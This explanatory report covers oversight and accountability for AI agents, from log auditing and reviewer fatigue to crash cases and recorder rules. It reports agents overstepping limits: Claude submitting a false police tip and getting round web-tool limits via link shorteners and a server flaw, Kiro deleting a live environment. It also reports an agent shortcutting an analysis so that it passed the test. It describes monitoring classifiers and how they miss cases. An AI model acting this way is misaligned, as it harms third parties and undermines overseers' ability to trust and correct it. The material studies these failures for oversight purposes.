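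The case for auditing comes from an experiment on fruit flies. The laboratory had filmed a group of flies while a small light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare their speeds in each condition. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted error and the test marked them correct. The scientists found the shortcut when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. On another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and a reviewer who checked only the result would have had no warning.

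But reading how an agent worked takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. A reviewer reading at an ordinary speed would need about half an hour to check the two city names against the log.

Live monitoring adds time pressure, so the reviewer needs a quick check. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it misses subtler faults. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves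 data between them can shift every label by a frame, and the graph would still look fine.

Steering avoids some of these problems by ruling out known mistakes beforehand, but it moves the work to the user. The scientists argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. The agent fills any gaps with its own assumptions, but a user who specifies too much has done most of the thinking and might as well have done the task. Written instructions also help with audits, because a reviewer can check the log against a rule such as "average each fly first."

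Passi and Singh conclude that developers usually give people ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but not the knowledge to use them well. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Their evidence comes from a small number of cases in a laboratory set up to find agents' failures, and an office worker with a deadline would probably have found fewer.

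### Reviewers who lose their skill

Bainbridge worried that operators would forget how to do the job they were supposed to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee agents. The person approving an agent's steps is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. They have to judge each step as an expert would while remembering the whole plan. After many routine approval requests, people stop paying attention and start relying on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

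According to Mitchell and colleagues, the damage continues after the session ends. People who hand over the difficult parts of a task get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something is off, and beginners may never acquire these skills. Developers often train models on human feedback, so there may also be a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve bad actions and a developer trains the next model on those approvals, that model learns to treat such actions as acceptable.

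This position paper reviews other people's research, some of which is only distantly related to agents. One cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The study's results support that finding only tentatively, and they don't show that these people would miss an agent's mistakes.

The evidence that skill can fade is firmer in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for, and the doctors were also doing more examinations in total. But if the fall is real, it happened within months to specialists with long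 experience.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable, as it was with mental arithmetic. It matters more for reviewers, because the agent may be eroding the skill that a company relies on to catch the agent's errors.

### A false tip that took 81 days to report

People who read an agent's records afterwards don't have to keep up with it as it works, but someone still has to read them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

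Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. In Passi and Singh's terms, this was a failure of steering. Anyone who had read the transcript that day could have spotted the false tip in a minute or two.

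Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never passed to an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So the tip did little harm, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The order in which Anthropic searched its records probably explains much of the delay. It began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which Claude tries to break into practice systems and is supposed to have no internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and helped to identify three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came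 across that set in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This found the four known cases again and no others as serious. People could not have reviewed all 481 million by hand, since at one minute each, that would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. The 9.2 million alone would have taken nearly 80 years.

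Anthropic searched for milder incidents only after looking for serious break-ins, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides the form, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

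Looking for the worst incidents first is sensible, but people affected by the milder ones have to wait, and they may not consider them mild. The police department referred in its statement to real victims and grieving families. A search for break-ins may also miss a polite message typed into a public form, because it doesn't look like an attack.

The episode supports keeping records, because Anthropic could hardly have found the tip without the transcripts. It also shows that stored transcripts offer little protection until someone reviews them, and the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in suggest the same. The number of incidents the search missed is unknown. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, and the review is still going on.

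### What makes review work better

The simplest improvement is to send reviewers fewer requests. An employee who has an hour a day for 400 requests can spend nine seconds on each. With 20 requests, the same hour allows three minutes each, enough to open the customer's file. The company has to choose the right 20, and it shouldn't leave that choice entirely to the agent, which may not detect its own unusual or dangerous steps.

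Reviewers also do better if they have to think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs such as having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its approval screen by user preference could easily end up with the least effective one.

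When actions don't need approval in advance, a reviewer can check a random sample of them afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week and a reviewer looks at 5% of them. If 20 of the actions are bad, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over four weeks it rises to 98%. If only two are bad, the weekly chance is under 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a mistake that an agent makes repeatedly, but it will probably miss a single bad email, even one that does someone serious harm.

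Airport screening machines insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Real weapons are rare, so the false images give staff something to find and show managers how often they find it. A company could similarly plant bad requests among its agent's real ones to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were more obvious than real ones.

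The reviewer doesn't have to be quick when an action can be delayed or undone. For example, an email system that holds each message for an hour gives an employee time to cancel it. If the employee does nothing, the message is sent rather than held for approval, so the delay is better suited to mistakes that people tend to notice late than to mistakes they don't notice at all.

None of this helps if the reviewer can't act. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, demand a new run or contest its output, and give those people time and training. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure that others designed. Some say this happened to the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash. Even with formal authority, an employee who has twice stopped a profitable agent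 unnecessarily might hesitate the third time, unless managers have made it clear that they expect some false alarms.

### Software as the reviewer

Companies increasingly use other AI systems for part of the reviewing. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a Codex feature that sends borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent for final approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

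Software of this kind doesn't get bored, and it can read every action as it happens. It can also make the human reviewer's job easier. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are bad, and an AI reviewer flags 200, including 45 of the bad ones. The person then reads only those 200, and nearly a quarter of them are bad, compared with one in 200 before. If Wolfe's results carry over from pictures to actions, the person will also miss a smaller share of the bad actions they read.

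But AI reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems. According to Rijo, Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October report, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence of how they will handle cases nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic has therefore kept live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably.

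In the example, the person would see the five bad actions that the AI reviewer missed only by also checking actions it had passed. Reading a random 5% of those 9,800 actions would add 490 to the original 200 and give the person about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five.

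## Who has been held responsible after incidents

When an automated system and its reviewers both miss a mistake, the people harmed will want someone to answer for it. Some philosophers think learning systems can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Other researchers worry that courts and the public will blame someone anyway, usually the person nearest the system. Four well-known incidents give some evidence on both claims, but too little to show what usually happens.

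### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, because people know how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. He then argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
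2. A manufacturer hands control to the user by specifying what a machine will do. The user answers for what it does within that specification, and the manufacturer answers for departures from it.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
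5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to be fairly responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method and couldn't have known this would happen. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so the delay isn't an ordinary defect. Matthias thinks people won't give up such machines and will need new ways to assign responsibility.

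In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that no one could fairly be held responsible, because the programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make unexpected choices, the commander never ordered the attack, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow believes that armies may fight only if someone can answer for the deaths they cause, so he concludes that they shouldn't use such weapons.

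The weak point in Matthias's argument is that he infers a lack of control from unpredictable actions. He admits in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics about a machine's performance because they can't guarantee that it will avoid errors. But people routinely use statistics to control risks. If a company knows that its agent discloses private data in one email in a thousand, it can't predict which emails will do so, but it should expect about a thousand disclosures if it lets the agent send a million. The company controls whether the agent sends those emails, so it seems fair to hold it responsible for the disclosures.

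### Three replies

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He points out that people can hold each other responsible by judging someone's character, demanding an explanation or imposing consequences. Even if nobody deserves blame for the lift's behaviour, the manufacturer can explain what went wrong and fix it.

Peter Königs is less sure that gaps never occur, but he doubts that they matter much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks those who believe in gaps to specify when one appears and why anyone should worry about it. Matthias himself describes an accident with no one to blame, in which a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, and society bears the cost. This reply works better for a lost vehicle than for an injured stranger,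 who may reasonably object that a company chose to take the risk and made money from it.

A third reply is that someone can accept responsibility beforehand. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a senior officer could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A person who guarantees a friend's loan makes a similar promise and has to pay even if the default is entirely the friend's fault. The promise ensures that someone answers for the harm, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame. A company could also make a scapegoat of a junior employee by persuading them to sign, so the person who accepts responsibility should have the power to restrict the system or switch it off.

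### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

Elish studied several prominent accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the pilots had much less control than the blame implied, though she doesn't claim they made no mistakes. Her study shows how blame came to exceed control in a few cases, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

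Elish and Matthias could both be right. If nobody had enough control to deserve blame, blaming anyone is unfair. But a company that chose a badly designed system may have had plenty of control, and blaming the operator would then hide an ordinary failure by the company's managers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

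Uber's data let the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her previous movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

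The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action, to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez often looked down during the trip, and police concluded that a television show was streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the camera footage that could have shown drivers looking away.

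Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, the only conviction for the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

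People at Uber chose the one-second delay and the smaller crew, so the evidence doesn't suggest a responsibility gap. It fits Elish's account better, but only in part, because Vasquez wasn't watching the road, which was her main job. Still, she had no say in how the car braked or whether someone sat beside her.

The available records may have affected who faced charges. A camera had filmed Vasquez's face throughout the trip, but there was probably no comparable record of the meetings where managers discussed crew sizes. It is also easier to prove that one driver looked away than that one manager was criminally careless in a decision several people made. A detailed log of a system's actions can therefore draw more attention to its operator than to the people who designed the job.

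### A missing file in Florida

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible throughout. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

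The most important record was a "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car's cameras and software had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded this file to Tesla moments after the impact and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Benavides's family and Angulo sued. They began asking for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had no snapshot.

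In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it contained. A hacker working for the plaintiffs objected because starting it could overwrite its data. He worked from a copy, and within minutes found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida found in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had the data all along but had failed to find it through negligence, not deliberate concealment. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data. She refused to treat the car as defective without a trial, partly because the plaintiffs now had the evidence in time to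 use it.

Both sides then used the recovered file. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the file was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had detected the danger and still hadn't warned McGee that the road was ending.

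In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The file's absence may have affected the verdict as much as its contents did. Thadani and Siddiqui quote a person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial. Nobody can tell how much weight the jurors gave the dispute, but a jury is likely to question why a company can't find its own records.

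Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reject the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million.

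Other plaintiffs may find it harder to get similar evidence. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the data from a crash today. In October 2025, a different Florida judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two orders to hand over evidence in another death case, Electrek reports. Tesla also settles many claims before trial, which compensates victims but may mean the public never sees the records. In September 2026, it confidentially settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire engine, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

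### False accounts at the Post Office

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is the clearest example of the harm that false records can do, although the system was not AI and had little independence. Horizon, software from the technology company Fujitsu, kept the accounts of local post offices. Faults in it made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, make up the losses, and it prosecuted many of them.

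Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The increase was itself a warning that either subpostmasters had suddenly become far less honest or something was wrong with the way the Post Office was detecting theft.

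A legal rule made faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, hard to expose. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who used a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then abolished that requirement, and courts presumed that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Subpostmasters therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Lawyers for Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data before her trial.

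A group of 555 people sued the Post Office and forced it to disclose much more than it had before. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. The claimants settled for about £58 million, most of which went to legal and funding costs. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England and Wales, and most of the compensation since then has come from public money. Police are investigating people connected with the prosecutions, but in 2025 they didn't expect any trials before 2027.

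That special law covers only Horizon, but some convictions relied on Capture, a program the Post Office used before Horizon. Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (June 2026) that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that these convictions were unsafe.

The presumption that computers work also seems to remain in place. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing it. In September 2026, the government's website still listed the call for views as closed and gave no outcome.

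An agent's log could cause the same trouble. Suppose it contains a false record that an employee approved a forbidden payment. If the company accuses the employee of fraud, the court will start by presuming that the software worked, and the employee may need the company's own records to prove otherwise. Going back to the old rule might not help. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both the old rule and the presumption outdated for AI output. An AI system can work exactly as its developer intended and still write something false, so proof that the computer was "working properly" would establish very little.

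A better rule would require anyone who relies on a disputed log to explain how the software creates it and disclose the software's known faults. That would add work to some prosecutions. But most defendants have no reason to dispute a routine text message or timestamp, so courts could limit the requirement to records that matter to the verdict.

### Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's programming agent Kiro fix a problem. The Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem.

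The harm was small: the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action by default, and that users decide what it may do without asking (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

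Others put more of the responsibility on the tool and on the way Amazon deployed it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review its changes. Amazon required peer review for access to live systems only afterwards. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable". The Financial Times also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says that account is entirely false.

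The two explanations are compatible. Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment without the broad permissions, but a careful engineer with the same permissions would probably have tried a less drastic repair first. Both the permissions and Kiro's choice would therefore count as decisive errors under Zhang and colleagues' test.

"User error" is also vague about who made the error. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system autonomous can hide the decisions people made about its training, permissions and deployment. Amazon avoids that mistake by attributing the incident to a human decision about access. But "user error" suggests that an individual engineer was at fault, when Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and chose not to require a second reviewer. If the user had been an outside customer, the same explanation would have shifted the loss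 from Amazon to someone else.

A complete log might not settle who was responsible either. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user can approve dozens of individual steps without authorising the result. The engineers apparently authorised Kiro to fix a problem, but it isn't clear that anyone decided it could delete a live environment to do so. Huang suggests that people should approve the intended result before an agent starts. An auditor could then compare the actual result with the approved one, although an agent can still reach an approved result by dangerous means.

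Outsiders can't check any of this because AWS never published its internal report on the incident. The public information comes from four unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times and from Amazon's response. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar problem with a later series of outages on Amazon's shopping site and app. An internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. Without access to the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was an honest correction or an attempt to protect the company's products.

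Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in Nolan's headline, had no such dispute. Claude Code erased his website's live database after a setup mistake on his new laptop. He published an account, blamed himself for relying on the agent too much, and recovered the data with help from AWS. He was the user, the deployer and the main victim, so Anthropic was the only other party he could have blamed.

### Did better records move the blame?

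The table compares who could have reduced the risk with who bore the consequences.

| Incident | Who could have reduced the risk most | How outsiders got the record | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber's managers and engineers | Uber gave data to federal investigators | The safety driver, by conviction; Uber, by settlement |
| Tesla | The driver at the time; Tesla through its design | Experts recovered it from the car | The driver and Tesla, subject to appeal |
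| Horizon | The Post Office and Fujitsu | 555 people sued | First the subpostmasters, then mostly taxpayers |
| Kiro | Amazon | They didn't, apart from leaks | Amazon, with little visible harm |

The more powerful party seems to have been given more of the blame only after outsiders obtained the records. Tesla had held the snapshot since the first evening, and Fujitsu knew about many of Horizon's faults for years, but the records didn't help the victims while those companies held them. If the plaintiffs hadn't found the car's computer, the jury would have had much less evidence about what Autopilot had detected, and might well have blamed the driver alone.

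The Uber case shows that access to data may not be enough to make a company criminally liable. Investigators had excellent data and published the company's failings, but only the driver faced criminal charges. Uber paid the victim's family long before anyone had analysed most of that data. The company may simply have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, but the early payment supports the view that victims can get money without a full reconstruction of the crash.

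Collecting more data could by itself make blame less fair, because software often records operators more closely than it records executives. To correct this, a company would have to record the reasons for its decisions about permissions, staffing and known faults, as well as its agent's actions. At Uber, that would have included who approved the one-second delay and what they knew about its risks.

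Four incidents can't establish a general rule, especially since three of them became famous partly because someone uncovered hidden evidence. There may be many cases in which a company's private records led it to accept responsibility and pay quietly, and many in which nobody ever found the record.

### Investigating without blame

The sole purpose of aviation accident investigations is to prevent accidents, under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty behind the international rules on flying. Investigators don't assign blame or liability, and any legal proceedings should be separate from their work.

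Accident investigators have two reasons to avoid assigning blame. People talk more openly if their answers won't send them to prison, and a search for blame can stop too soon. A court may be able to decide a case once it knows that a pilot made a mistake. An investigator also needs to ask why the instruments confused the pilot and whether other crews could make the same mistake, because an airline or manufacturer can change those things.

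People and companies can still face consequences when safety investigations are kept separate from decisions about blame. France tried Air France and Airbus for manslaughter over flight 447 after a separate safety investigation. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, but a national authority can release them if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. In the United States, lawyers can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can obtain much of the underlying data.

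The same arrangement could help with AI incidents. Companies might cooperate more readily with outside inquiries. The Hugging Face investigators knew their report might discourage such cooperation. Amazon says it has reviewed its own errors for over two decades to learn from them, but these reviews are private. An independent body could collect such lessons from many companies and warn others before they repeat a mistake.

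Aviation investigators avoid assigning blame, but they also have legal powers to collect evidence, and large passenger aircraft must carry flight recorders. Most AI developers have no comparable duty. Governments would need the power to demand records before they adopted the no-blame approach. Otherwise, companies could share whatever they liked and be safer from lawsuits, while the public learned little.

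Governments would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. Airliners crash rarely enough for investigators to spend a year or more on each crash. Agents may make thousands of small mistakes a day, so investigators could take only the most serious or unfamiliar cases and leave the rest to companies, insurers and ordinary courts.

Victims would need protection too. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon used the collision snapshot in court, and might have been unable to prove their case if a rule had reserved it for safety investigators. A fairer rule would keep interviews and investigators' opinions out of lawsuits, so that engineers could speak openly about bad design decisions, but would require the company to give victims the original logs.

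## What is allowed on roads, in aircraft, in markets, in medicine and in offices

Crash investigators usually have a flight recorder because the law requires large airliners to carry one. Governments have similar rules for cars, trading software and medical devices, which let a system act without approval under certain conditions. Most office agents are not covered by such rules. The rules differ in what a system may do alone, what someone must record, who is responsible for harm, and why regulators chose them.

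### Cars that need a working recorder

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates in its lane for long periods without input from the driver. The driver has to stay available but doesn't approve the car's actions. The system may drive at up to 130 km/h, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

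The car may start driving itself only if its data recorder is working. If the recorder fails during the trip, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver ignores the request, the car begins to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. This rule is one of the closest to the view that a system should act alone only to the extent that its actions are recorded.

The record is quite narrow and is meant to show how control passed between the car and the driver. It lists when and how the system was switched on or off, each request to take over and the reason for it, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious faults. Every entry has a date, a time and a way to identify the software version. The times need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres, but the record must show the order of entries with the same time. The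 data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard tests, and the maker must protect it against manipulation.

A recorder like this can show whether a person or the software was driving, but often not why the car crashed. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown that Uber's software was in control, but not that the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

The regulation leaves liability to national law. Liability often depends on whether the driver or the system was in control, which the recorder shows. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, compares the recorder to an aircraft's black box. In Britain, the law makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, so an entry showing that the driver took control two seconds before a crash could do much to help that company avoid liability.

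### Rules for cars with no driver

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A driverless car has no driver to take back control, so the rules put most of the burden on the manufacturer before the car goes on sale.

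The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety programme and monitor its cars on the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no numerical standard of performance. Manufacturers can therefore argue that their own cars are safe enough, and much depends on how sceptical the authorities are.

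The recorder must capture more than the one for lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data. One is a list of timed events, such as the system switching on or leaving the conditions it was designed for. The other is a continuous series of measurements around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a correction, drafted in April 2026, that makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

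A seven-second recording would have covered the critical part of both car crashes described earlier, because each car detected what it was about to hit only in the last few seconds. But images don't show how the software classified what was in front of the car. The recording would also miss an earlier cause, such as a faulty update the night before.

The recorder stores this detail only when triggered. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and parts suppliers, object that several of the triggers are unreliable signs of a crash in a heavy vehicle. They consider sudden braking too sensitive a trigger for data the vehicle must keep for months. But a less sensitive trigger could miss a collision with a cyclist, because the impact may barely slow a lorry.

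The rules are expected to take effect in January 2027, but they will not bind every country equally, because the forum adopted the same text under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which covers Europe and Japan among others, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country that decides it can't adopt the rules gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. American robotaxi companies would still have to report crashes under a separate federal scheme, which NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew in a shorter form.

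### Airliners

An airliner's autopilot can fly most of a route and, at suitably equipped airports, land the aircraft, but two pilots still supervise it. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

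The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude and the position of the controls, and a second recorder records sound in the cockpit. Manufacturers build the memory units to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. Investigators could still read the recorders from Air France flight 447 after nearly two years almost 4,000 metres down in the Atlantic.

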